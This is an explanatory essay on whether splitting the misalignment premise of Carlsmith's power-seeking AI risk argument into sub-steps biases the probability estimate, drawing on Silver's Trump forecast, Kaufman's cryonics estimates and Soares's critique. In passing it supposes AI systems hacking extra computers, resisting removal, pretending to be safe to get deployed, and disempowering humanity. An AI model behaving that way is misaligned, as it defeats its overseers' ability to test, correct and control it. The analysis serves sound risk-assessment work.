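# The multiple-stage fallacy objection to splitting the AI misalignment premise

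## The misalignment premise, the chain rule and the objection

The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged error in estimating probabilities. A person who commits it lists the steps required for an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and ends up with a figure that is much too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the name in 2016 while criticising a forecast about an American election. Critics have since often raised the same objection to estimates of AI catastrophe risk that multiply the probabilities of separate steps.

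One of those steps usually concerns misalignment, which roughly means AI systems pursuing things that nobody meant them to pursue. The misalignment premise is the claim that the advanced systems people build will seek power in ways nobody intended, or that such power-seeking systems will be much easier to build than safe ones. This claim can be divided further by asking whether alignment is hard, whether tests would catch a failure, and whether a company would release the system anyway. Critics say that each extra question tends to lower the final probability, whatever the truth about AI. Defenders reply that a claim with many requirements is less probable than it feels, and that dividing it makes the requirements explicit.

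### What counts as misaligned

The chain of steps in this dispute comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the system's designers did not intend it and it arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because its objective was the one its designers intended. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

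Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it serves. He worries instead about misaligned power-seeking, meaning active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, such as hacking into extra computers or resisting removal from the grid. He expects capable planners with faulty objectives to tend towards this by default, because power is useful for almost any objective.

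Other writers define misalignment differently, and the definition affects the probability. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view. Leonard Dung applies it to any model whose goals or values don't match those its designers want it to have. Under definitions this broad, a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned, and it would not be surprising if advanced systems were too. Thorstad objects that an argument for catastrophe requires much stronger misalignment, such as systems that care much too little about whether humans lose control of their future. Two people who assign the misalignment premise probabilities of 95% and 20% may therefore differ only in how they define misalignment.

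### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that certain other claims are true. The usual notation is P(B|A), read as "the probability of B given A", and the definition is

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

provided that A has some chance of being true. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). With a third claim the same move gives the chain rule:

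P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

The pattern extends to any number of claims. It is an identity, so it holds for any claims in any order, whether or not they are independent. The claims need to be independent only if we multiply the unconditional probabilities P(A), P(B) and P(C) instead.

Suppose a traveller has to catch two trains, and each runs on time on 70% of days. If delays on the two lines were independent, both trains would be on time on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of days. But suppose most delays come from snow, which hits both lines at once. If the first train is on time, it probably isn't snowing, so the traveller might give the second train a 90% chance of being on time. The chance that both are on time is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Snow is a common cause, an underlying fact that makes several steps likely or unlikely together. The short cut of multiplying 0.7 by 0.7 gives too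 low an answer because it ignores the snow.

So the chain rule cannot be the fallacy. If a chain of steps gives too low a probability, either some of the numbers were wrong or the outcome did not need all of the steps. An outcome is conjunctive if it needs all of several things to happen, and disjunctive if it needs only one of them. The chain rule gives the probability of a conjunction, so whoever uses it has to check that the outcome is conjunctive.

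### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world is accurate enough to represent what gaining power over humans would achieve. Carlsmith splits his argument for catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The last column below shows the product of his probabilities up to and including each row.

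| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
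| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. When he put low-end and high-end figures into the premises, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was focused on. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't say there which premises' probabilities had changed.

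The argument is still in use. Thorstad (2026) treats it as a leading formulation of the case for concern and labels premise 3 "Alignment Difficulty". Thorstad also drops the conditions that tie each premise to the ones before it. That does no harm in a paper about whether the premises are true, but multiplying their probabilities requires restoring the conditions.

### What premise 3 says, and what it means to split it

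Premise 3, the misalignment premise of the power-seeking report, is a claim about the relative difficulty of two engineering problems, not a prediction that advanced AI will be misaligned. The first problem is to build an APS system that would never engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input it will in fact receive, which Carlsmith calls being practically PS-aligned. The second is to build an APS system that would engage in misaligned power-seeking once deployed but still looks at least superficially attractive to deploy, whether or not the people deciding know about the fault. The premise is true if the first problem is much harder than the second.

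Because the premise concerns difficulty, it could be true even if developers do the harder work and succeed in aligning their systems. Premise 4 covers whether dangerous systems are deployed and do serious damage. Premise 3 also concerns only the inputs that a system will actually receive. Carlsmith expects full alignment, meaning good behaviour on every physically possible input, to be very difficult compared with building something useful that falls short of it. He finds the difficulty of practical alignment much harder to judge, because developers can limit what a system is able to do and control the circumstances it meets. Someone could therefore be nearly sure that early APS systems will have flawed objectives and still give premise 3 a probability of 40%.

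To split a step is to replace it with two or more sub-steps and estimate those instead. Carlsmith's own explanation of his 40% suggests a natural place to cut. Part of his uncertainty is about the absolute difficulty of practical alignment: by the time people can build APS systems at all, training hard against observable power-seeking might already go a long way. The rest is about relative difficulty. A dangerous system has to look attractive, perhaps by pretending to be safe, and Carlsmith thinks that ordinary testing would expose many systems that aren't actively deceiving anyone. He also thinks that competition, or plain misjudgement, could lead people to deploy risky systems anyway. He gives no separate figures for the two parts, but someone else could write:

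- 3a: practical alignment of APS systems is hard in absolute terms;
- 3b: given 3a, misaligned systems that look attractive to deploy are much easier to build.

If premise 3 is true exactly when 3a and 3b are both true, the chain rule says that its probability is the probability of 3a times the probability of 3b given 3a. Someone who assigns 40% to premise 3 and 80% to 3a is therefore committed to 50% for 3b given 3a. If they assign 60% to 3a instead, they are committed to about 67%. The product is 40% either way, so a correct split leaves the probability of premise 3 unchanged.

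However, "exactly when" may be too strong. If aligned systems are fairly easy to build but misaligned ones are far easier still, premise 3 is true and 3a is false. This case is a missed route, meaning a way for the outcome to happen even though a step in the chain is false. The product of the probabilities of 3a and 3b leaves it out, so the estimator would have to add its probability separately to get the total right.

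Suppose someone starts at 40%, splits the premise in this way, and says "50%, I suppose" to each half. The product is 25%, so the person now holds two inconsistent estimates even though nothing about AI has changed. Perhaps the split exposed a requirement they had overlooked, which would make 25% the better estimate, or perhaps they answered 50% twice without much thought and 40% was better. The arithmetic doesn't show which is the case, and most of the argument over the multiple-stage fallacy is about how to tell.

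The probabilities of Carlsmith's other five premises multiply to about 0.128, so the overall risk is 0.128 times the probability given to premise 3. At 40%, the overall risk is 5.1%. At the half-hearted splitter's 25% it is 3.2%, and at 20% it is 2.6%. With the other figures held fixed, even certainty about premise 3 would raise the overall risk to only 12.8%, and premise 3 would have to rise to about 78% to lift it above 10%.

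Carlsmith also tried the reverse, merging his six premises into three, in an appendix meant as a first check on this kind of bias. He keeps the feasibility of APS systems at 65%. He gives the misalignment premise 35%, a little lower than before because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build such systems, and combines everything after it into a single premise at 20%. The product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the six-premise version. This agreement is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and says he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

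### Six stages to a nomination

The objection began with an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article on Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump was leading in the polls, but Silver argued that he would have to survive six stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives 1.6%, and Silver's headline figure was 2%.

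By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two remained, so the 50% figures implied a 25% chance of the nomination. Traders on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, put his chance at 74% according to Yudkowsky, or 75% according to Arbital's slightly later account. Trump won the nomination. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* recounts that Silver conceded the nomination to him after Ted Cruz left the race, and wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

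Yudkowsky published his criticism while the contest was still open. He had previously called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and the usual advice for avoiding it is to remember that each added detail makes a story less probable. Yudkowsky thought that people were using this advice to make any event look improbable. He found three faults.

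Yudkowsky's main charge is that people condition poorly on the earlier stages. A person judging the fifth stage has to imagine a world in which the first four happened, and then ask what else would be true in that world. Yudkowsky guesses that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had just won a string of primaries. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule is not enough, because people who only suppose that a surprising thing has happened revise their beliefs much less than people who watch it happen.

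Yudkowsky also says that people overlook other routes to an outcome and treat stages as necessary when the outcome could happen without them. He did not think this had played a critical part in Silver's forecast. The later Arbital entry does give an example from it. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had counted as the sixth never took place.

The remaining fault is a habit of giving middling probabilities. If people are reluctant to go above 80% or so for anything, a long enough list of steps will drive any outcome towards zero, even when the readers supply the numbers themselves. A motivated sceptic has a reason to keep the list growing. Yudkowsky worked out what the March market price required of the two stages that were left: something like 90% for the delegates and then 80% for the convention, which multiply to 72%. Without a market to point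 to, he says, figures like these would have sounded overconfident, above all to readers who know that events people call 90% likely tend to happen less often than that. (Arbital has the same two numbers the other way round, 80% for the delegates and 90% for the convention. The price of the final outcome fixes the product and leaves the factors open.)

Yudkowsky advised giving up this style of reasoning altogether. His colleague Nate Soares later accused the power-seeking report of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He cites it but keeps his chain, arguing that a direct guess can have hidden requirements of its own.

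### How much one failed forecast can show

Trump's nomination is some evidence that 2% was too low. Silver later accepted a starting figure of 10–12%, according to Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. The nomination was about seven times as probable on a forecast of 11% as on one of 1.6%, so it favours the higher figure by that factor. But events with a 2% chance happen about once in fifty tries, and neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital bases the case on the 2% figure. Both allow that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance.

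Their sharper claim is about the last two stages, where Silver's figures implied 25% and the market implied 74%. The gap is large and in the direction that poor conditioning would produce, but part of it may be due to news that nobody could have had in August 2015. The correct conditional probability then had to average over all the ways Trump might get through the first four stages, whether narrowly or easily. By March 2016, traders knew which of those had happened, how large his wins were and which rivals were left.

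If Silver's first four stages stay at 50% each and the market's combined 74% replaces his last two, the forecast rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Correcting the bad conditioning at the end of the chain therefore roughly triples the estimate, but leaves it at less than half of the 11% Silver later thought right. To reach 11%, he would also have needed about 62% for each of the first four stages.

The cause of the rest of the gap is disputed, and the rival explanations don't involve stages. According to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, Silver concluded that FiveThirtyEight had built no statistical model and had presented "subjective odds" as percentages. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, which left little history to build a model on. Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, was more critical. He thought the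 data had pointed to Trump for a long time and Silver had gone beyond them. In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang argued that an observer could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016, and that his nomination was close to inevitable by early February.

Silver's later figures give these explanations some support. Morris reports that Silver still gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance in early January 2016, before any state had voted. The six-stage chain can't account for that number, because even if Trump had already passed the first two stages, four more at 50% each would give him only 6%. Silver had evidently stopped using the chain by then, and his estimate was still far too low. A forecaster who underrates a candidate will do so whether or not he splits the forecast into stages. Separating the effect of the method from that of the forecaster's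 judgement would require many forecasts, made both with and without splitting, and the Trump case is a single forecast made one way.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) was deciding whether to sign up at about $300 a year, which he reckoned was worth it if the chance of revival was better than 1 in 33. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong, including botched paperwork, obstructive relatives, a bankrupt cryonics company and a technology that never arrives, and put a probability on each. Yudkowsky accused the post of ignoring conditioning and alternative routes, and of inviting middling probabilities.

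Jeff Kaufman replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He agreed that people can mislead themselves with this method but denied that he had done so. He said his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote to the original post had explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had left out alternative routes because he saw only one main path to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it as a computer simulation. He put the probability of physically reviving the body below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue from ice are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had set his threshold for signing up before building the model and would have signed up if the result had met it.

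Kaufman conceded two points. The many entries marked "other" in his first version had added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he had cut them back in a revision. He also accepted that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and then reason as if one had seen them, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's statement expanded on this second point. Kaufman's figures gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, there would presumably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had grown into a large and successful industry, and the technology for revival would also be more likely in that world. An author can label a figure "conditional" without fully working out what the condition implies.

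Kaufman's revision contains a small, unintended test of the claim about middling probabilities. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman asked a group of acquaintances 24 questions, telling them to assume in each answer that every earlier step had succeeded. He reports six sets of answers, including his own. The chances of revival ranged from roughly 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. The most hopeful respondent, Kelly, gave a 35% chance of failure over the whole list, which means an average chance of about 98% of getting past each question. At 90% per question, the chance of revival would have been 8%. So at least one person was willing to give extreme answers, and a chain of 24 steps did not push everyone's estimate close to zero.

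Kaufman's total differed from the others' mostly because of one question, whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. He put the chance that they don't at 95%, after reading a neuroscientist's account of the damage; the others ranged from 0% to 60%. If he had used another respondent's 33% and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 110. Listing the steps helped trace the disagreement about the total to a question on which a neuroscientist's opinion was relevant. Comparing six people's estimates can't show whether their totals were accurate, and no outcome exists to check them against.

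Kaufman defended the method with an example from business. To estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something, companies routinely multiply the rates at which people pass from each stage to the next. He reports that these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guesses at the overall rate, though he cites no figures. He also argued that two alleged failures were too little evidence to declare a fallacy, and asked for more examples, good or bad.

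The sales funnel shows that multiplying stages need not mislead, but its rates can be measured, unlike those in the disputed cases. A company measures the rate at its payment page among people who actually reached that page, so the rate is already conditional on the earlier stages and reflects common causes, such as a customer's eagerness to buy. For premise 4 of the power-seeking report, nobody can observe a set of worlds in which the first three premises came true and count how many went on to suffer a trillion dollars of damage, so Carlsmith had to imagine those worlds.

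## Why adding steps can lower the answer

When nobody can measure the rate at a step, the estimator has to pick a number, and many people are reluctant to pick one close to 0% or 100%. This reluctance has a limited effect on a single estimate but compounds in a chain, because every figure below 100% lowers the product, even if it was set below 100% only out of caution. Yudkowsky lists this last among the three faults he describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, and Nate Soares made it central to his case against the power-seeking report.

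### The 1 in 2^n argument

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares imagines someone who breaks an argument into n steps and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each one. That person will say something like 50% every time, so the product will be near 1 in 2^n whatever the argument is about. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith had written his argument with six premises and with three, and had reached about 5% each time. Soares points out that 5% is between 1.5% and 12.5%, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%, and worries that Carlsmith's probabilities mostly reflect how he laid out the argument.

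Someone who refuses to be confident about any single step ends up about 98% confident that the six-step outcome won't happen, which seems odd for a cautious person. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, made this point in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), arguing that a 5% chance of disaster is just as bold a prediction as a 95% chance. The objection is that underconfidence about the steps makes people overconfident that the outcome won't happen. This also answers a reader's complaint under Yudkowsky's post that overconfidence is far more common than underconfidence.

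The coincidence with 5% is weak evidence about Carlsmith in particular. The range from 1.5% to 12.5% is wide, and others had reached figures within it without his chain of premises. In the forum discussion, he mentions two surveys that predate his six premises, each with a figure of 5%. His probabilities also don't fit the 1 in 2^n argument. If he had been habitually assigning a middling figure, halving the number of steps would have left his typical figure unchanged and raised the total about eightfold. Instead, his typical figure (the geometric mean) fell from about 61% in the six-premise version to about 36% in the three-premise one, and the total fell from 5.1% to 4.6%. This shows that something other than a fixed habit was setting the numbers, though it may only have been a total he already had in mind. It can't show that his 5% is right, because he deliberately made the two versions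 agree.

### Soares's 77% and 69%

Soares also tried the method on himself. He started with the three-premise version and gave 85% to the feasibility of the systems, 95% to the misalignment premise and 95% to everything after it, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, chose six figures off the cuff to the nearest five points, and got 69%.

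| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. The misalignment premise | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
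| Product | 5.1% | 69% |

Soares took the eight-point drop as a sign that he had not fully avoided the fallacy either. He said his real probability of catastrophe was higher than both totals, partly because his conditional probabilities would probably rise if he thought about them longer.

About half of the drop comes from the misalignment premise, where Soares's answers are inconsistent. In the three-premise version, he gave the premise a 95% chance of being true if APS systems are feasible. In the six-premise version, he gave it 90% on the added assumption that there are strong incentives to build them. He was already certain of those incentives, so assuming them should not have changed his answer. The other half of the drop comes from the end of the chain, where a single 95% became 95% × 95% × 100%, or about 90%.

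This is what Soares expected to find, but the result rests on one person's quick guesses. Someone who believed 92.5% could round it to 90% or to 95%, and two such roundings would account for most of the drop. The drop also doesn't show which total was wrong. Soares concluded that 69% was too low, but a reader with different views about AI could equally conclude that 77% was too high and that going through the steps had corrected the overestimate.

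In the table, going from three premises to six changed Soares's total by a factor of about 1.1. Going from Carlsmith's beliefs to Soares's, with six premises both times, changes the total by a factor of about 13. Part of that gap may come from definitions, since Soares says he was thinking of his own, broader class of dangerous systems. But most of it looks like ordinary disagreement about AI, and Soares says that a gap so large implies significant disagreement of that kind. In the forum discussion, Carlsmith had already doubted that his critics would accept his figures for the premises and object only to his multiplying them.

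Premises 3 and 5 contribute most to the gap. On premise 3, Soares expects someone to deploy a system even if it doesn't look very safe, because pressure from rivals and governments will lead developers to talk themselves out of their worries. Carlsmith replies that he gives real weight to hopeful possibilities that Soares nearly rules out, such as "maybe they just do what you train them to do". He thinks their disagreement comes mostly from many such questions, where he gives substantial probability to "no" and Soares is more than 90% sure of "yes".

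### A model of middling answers

A simple model helps to separate the effect of the habit from the effect of the beliefs. Its formula is chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to anyone's estimates. Suppose that whenever a person's evidence supports a probability p, the person reports 0.8p + 0.1. They would then report 50% as 50%, 90% as 82%, 10% as 18%, and 100% as 90%. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) derives a formula of this shape from random errors in recalling past cases. *A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) found a pull towards the middle more than twice as strong as in this model in a group of students, although its formula for conditional probabilities is more complicated.

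Someone whose evidence supports 80% for the misalignment premise reports 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 74% if they estimate it whole. If they split it evenly into two sub-steps, each has a true conditional probability of about 89.4%, because 0.894 × 0.894 is about 0.8. They report 81.6% for each, and the product is 67%. The table continues the calculation, with columns for people whose evidence supports 40% and 5%.

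| Number of sub-steps | True probability 80% | True probability 40% | True probability 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (premise left whole) | 74% | 42% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 37% | 8% |
| 4 | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 8 | 35% | 19% | 3% |

In the 80% column, the answer starts too low and falls further with every split. By eight sub-steps, a claim that the person has good reason to believe looks more likely false than true. To get the right answer, they would have to report about 97% for each of the eight sub-steps, but their habit keeps them from going above 90%.

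In the 5% column, by contrast, a person who leaves the unlikely claim whole puts its probability at 14% instead of 5%. Splitting the claim in two removes most of the error, and splitting it in four removes almost all of it, but splitting it in eight gives 3%. The same habit therefore makes an undivided estimate too high and a finely divided one too low. One commenter in the forum discussion, who had experience of geopolitical forecasting, wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. He described using short chains to lower the figure by asking what else would have to be true. His longest chain, as far as he could remember, had four steps.

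With an even split, the model gives exactly the right answer when each sub-step has a true probability of 50%, because the habit doesn't change a 50% estimate. The whole claim then has a probability of 1 in 2^n, so Soares's figure is the break-even point in the model. Estimates are too low for claims more probable than that and too high for less probable ones. A chain of six evenly matched steps therefore understates a risk only if the true risk is above about 1.6%. Anyone who already believes the risk from AI is well above that level has reason to worry about such a chain. For someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand, the same chain would give too high a figure.

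Even with this habit, a person whose evidence supports 80% reports a much higher total than one whose evidence supports 5%, however many sub-steps they both use. The ratio between their answers grows from about 5 when they leave the premise whole to about 11 when they split it into eight sub-steps, which is closer to the 16 that their evidence supports. Long chains may therefore be a poor guide to the size of a risk but a fair guide to which of two risks is larger, provided both chains have about the same number of steps.

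### How much of Carlsmith's 5% the habit can explain

Running the model backwards on Carlsmith's six figures gives a rough check. If his figures were pulled towards the middle, his reported 65% would stand for a belief of about 69%, and his 80% for about 88%. His 95% for premise 6 is above the highest figure the model allows, so it can count as a certainty. But his two figures of 40% are below the middle, so the pull would have raised them, from 37.5%. Multiplying the six corrected figures gives 5.8%, close to the 5.1% from his original figures. The stronger pull that Costello and Watts found gives about the same result.

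Applying the habit to Soares's beliefs also shows how much it can lower a pessimist's estimate. Someone who agreed with Soares about every premise but had the habit would report 78%, 90%, 82%, 86%, 86% and 90%, for a total of 38%, far below Soares's 69%. That is still more than seven times Carlsmith's total.

So a reluctance to give extreme answers can't be the main reason for the 5%. It explains Carlsmith's 40% for the misalignment premise especially poorly, because someone who is drawn towards 50% and still says 40% must have started below 40%. If that figure is much too low, the cause must be something else, perhaps a mistake about alignment itself or a failure to imagine the world in which the earlier premises have come true.

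### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith names this bias in the report and offers his shorter version as a first step against it. Soares thinks criticism he and his colleagues made of an earlier draft may have prompted this. Carlsmith doesn't claim much for the shorter version, though he finds the cross-check "at least somewhat helpful". Soares accepts that three steps are better than six, because a style of argument that pushes every answer towards 12.5% does less harm than one that pushes every answer towards 1.5%. But he doesn't think shortening the chain would fix the bias, and he wants to see survival written out as a chain of requirements too.

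In his replies to Soares's comments, Carlsmith goes further in defending the splitting of arguments. He thinks every argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, which a good formulation captures. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing this should break it into its parts and multiply, since an estimate that ignored the parts would almost certainly be too high. He adds that some respectable-looking predictions are less obviously conjunctive, such as a very specific forecast of how a technology will develop over the next five years, made by someone with no control over it. A rule against splitting arguments would protect such forecasts from the scrutiny they need. He says the estimator needs a kind of taste in where to split an argument, so that the steps show the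 conjunctiveness it already has without adding more.

He also denies that his own argument has unnecessary steps. Even the intuitive case for worry has two, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result. He thinks three is close to the minimum: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real and non-trivial problem, and people fail to solve it and die. In his view, the argument needs all three, and reasonable people can be unsure of them for largely unrelated reasons. He says the same of the six-premise version.

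This is a good answer to the suggestion that multiplying is itself the mistake, and Soares agrees that some arguments really are conjunctive. It is a weaker answer to the worry about middling probabilities, because an argument can need all six of its steps while the person estimating them is still too timid about each one. All the parts of the lottery example are very improbable, so it doesn't test for timidity. In the model, an estimator would give about 10% to each of three nearly impossible events and get 0.1%, which is much too high. When the steps are real and nearly certain, timidity makes the answer too low instead, and choosing carefully where to split the argument doesn't prevent that.

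### Splitting premise 3 further

Carlsmith defends using three premises, or six, but his replies don't cover a version that divides the misalignment premise again. He says in his appendix that expanding the argument into many more premises might be valuable, because it could expose hidden conjunctiveness, but he doesn't attempt it. If three steps are close to the minimum, then a fourth, fifth or sixth needs its own justification.

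Suppose Carlsmith's evidence supports 40% for premise 3, and he has the habit for that premise only. In the model, he reports 42% if he leaves the premise whole, and the overall risk is 5.4%. The overall risk falls to 4.7% with two even sub-steps, 3.8% with four, and 2.5% with eight. Splitting one premise into eight would therefore more than halve the estimated risk of catastrophe without any new evidence about AI.

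We can test whether a sub-step is real by asking how it could turn out to be false. The person in the model has no answer, because they report 90% for something certain. Carlsmith usually has one. He gives 80% to strong incentives, and the missing 20% is mostly for worlds in which collections of specialised tools do the work and there is little need for a planning agent. He gives 65% to premise 4, and says that part of the missing 35% is for worlds in which small accidents warn people in time. A reader can dispute these scenarios, or say that they deserve 5% instead of 20%. An estimator who has no such scenario should give a probability close to 100%, and a sub-step at 100% doesn't lower the final answer. Soares treated premises 2 and 6 this way, so they didn't lower his.

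A second test, suggested by Carlsmith's remark about unrelated reasons for doubt, is whether some evidence would change the estimate for one sub-step but not the other. The earlier split of premise 3 passes this test fairly well. Sub-step 3a said that practical alignment is hard in absolute terms, and 3b that misaligned systems which look attractive to deploy are much easier to build. Experiments on whether training against visible power-seeking also removes the hidden kind would bear mostly on 3a. Evidence about how companies behave when a rival is about to release a product would bear on 3b and hardly at all on 3a. Some results would affect both. If systems learned to hide their faults from testers, for example, they would be harder to align and would also look more attractive to deploy. The two sub-steps are therefore distinct enough to be worth estimating separately, though they are not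 independent.

Carlsmith notes that a system will pretend to be safe only if it cares about what happens after its release, gains enough from being released, and isn't caught pretending. Someone might turn these three conditions into sub-steps, give each 70%, and report a 34% chance that misaligned systems look attractive. But the conditions are requirements for deception, so 34% is an estimate of a narrower claim, that misaligned systems look attractive because they deceive people. Carlsmith lists other ways for a dangerous system to look attractive, such as being very profitable while its owners overrate their control of it.

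An artificial split can be harder to spot when the sub-steps happen one after another. For example, someone might divide the difficulty of alignment into four sub-steps, in which the first serious attempt fails, then the second, the third and the fourth. At 80% each, the product is 41%. If a single deep obstacle defeats every attempt, the failure of the first makes the others nearly certain, so the last three sub-steps should be close to 100% and the product should stay near 80%. If developers learn something new from each attempt, each has its own chance of success, and the sub-steps describe real opportunities to avoid disaster. Carlsmith expects years of work on systems advanced enough to supply useful evidence, with steady progress along the way. Soares expects a short window between the first sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. They would disagree about whether these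 sub-steps are really separate for the same reasons they disagree about premise 3.

An estimator can also check for the habit of giving middling answers by estimating the whole premise as well as its parts. Kaufman says that such answers are something "you have to intentionally handle", and his example shows how the check exposes them. Suppose you give a 50% chance to your country going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. These answers contradict each other unless you think your country would only ever fight both at once. Splitting pushes the total up here because either war would be enough, but the same habit pushes the total down for premise 3 because all its parts have to be true.

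Such a check can apply Soares's standard that the conditional probabilities should be extreme enough that nobody could lower the total by dividing the claim again. The chain rule requires this of any correct split. If someone gives premise 3 a probability of 40%, then divides it and gets 25%, they should be able to name the requirement they had overlooked, such as that a faulty system must get through testing. If they can't, they have no reason to prefer 25%, and should raise the figures for the sub-steps until the product is 40% again.

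## Whether later steps are properly conditioned on earlier ones

An estimator who is willing to assign probabilities as high as 98% can still end up with a product that is too low if they estimate the later steps for the world as it is today, rather than for a world in which the earlier steps have come true. This error was Yudkowsky's main charge against Silver's forecast, and Carlsmith lists it first among the biases that might affect his own report.

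Carlsmith and Kaufman both label their probabilities conditional, but the label doesn't show how much they changed their estimates when they imagined the earlier steps coming true.

### Three sub-steps with a common cause

Suppose someone divides the misalignment premise into three sub-steps that all depend on whether alignment is hard or easy. Each sub-step has a 90% chance of being true if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. The estimator thinks hard and easy are equally likely, and once we know which it is, the sub-steps are independent.

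The first sub-step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If it turns out to be true, the odds that alignment is hard go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%, because the sub-step was three times as likely to be true if alignment is hard. The second sub-step therefore has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. If it is true as well, the odds go to 9:1, and the third sub-step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%.

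| Sub-step | Chance that alignment is hard, given the earlier sub-steps | Correct conditional probability | Correct product so far | Product if the estimator repeats 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |

Someone who gives 60% for all three sub-steps gets 21.6%, a little over half the right answer. Someone else might write "given the earlier sub-steps" beside each figure and really try to imagine those sub-steps, but adjust the figures only half as far as the evidence requires. They would say 60%, 67.5% and 72%, and get 29%. The error grows with the number of sub-steps. With six of this sort, the correct answer is 26.6%, and repeating 60% gives 4.7%.

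None of the correct figures here is extreme, so the mistake doesn't come from a reluctance to go near 100%, and it needs a different fix. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggests making the common cause a separate premise. If the main question is whether Trump is an effective campaigner, he says, forecasters should estimate that directly, though they would still have to count the worlds in which Trump wins without being one. In the alignment example, this means multiplying the chance that alignment is hard (50%) by the chance that all three sub-steps hold in that case (72.9%). This gives 36.5%, and the worlds where alignment is easy add the remaining 1.3 points.

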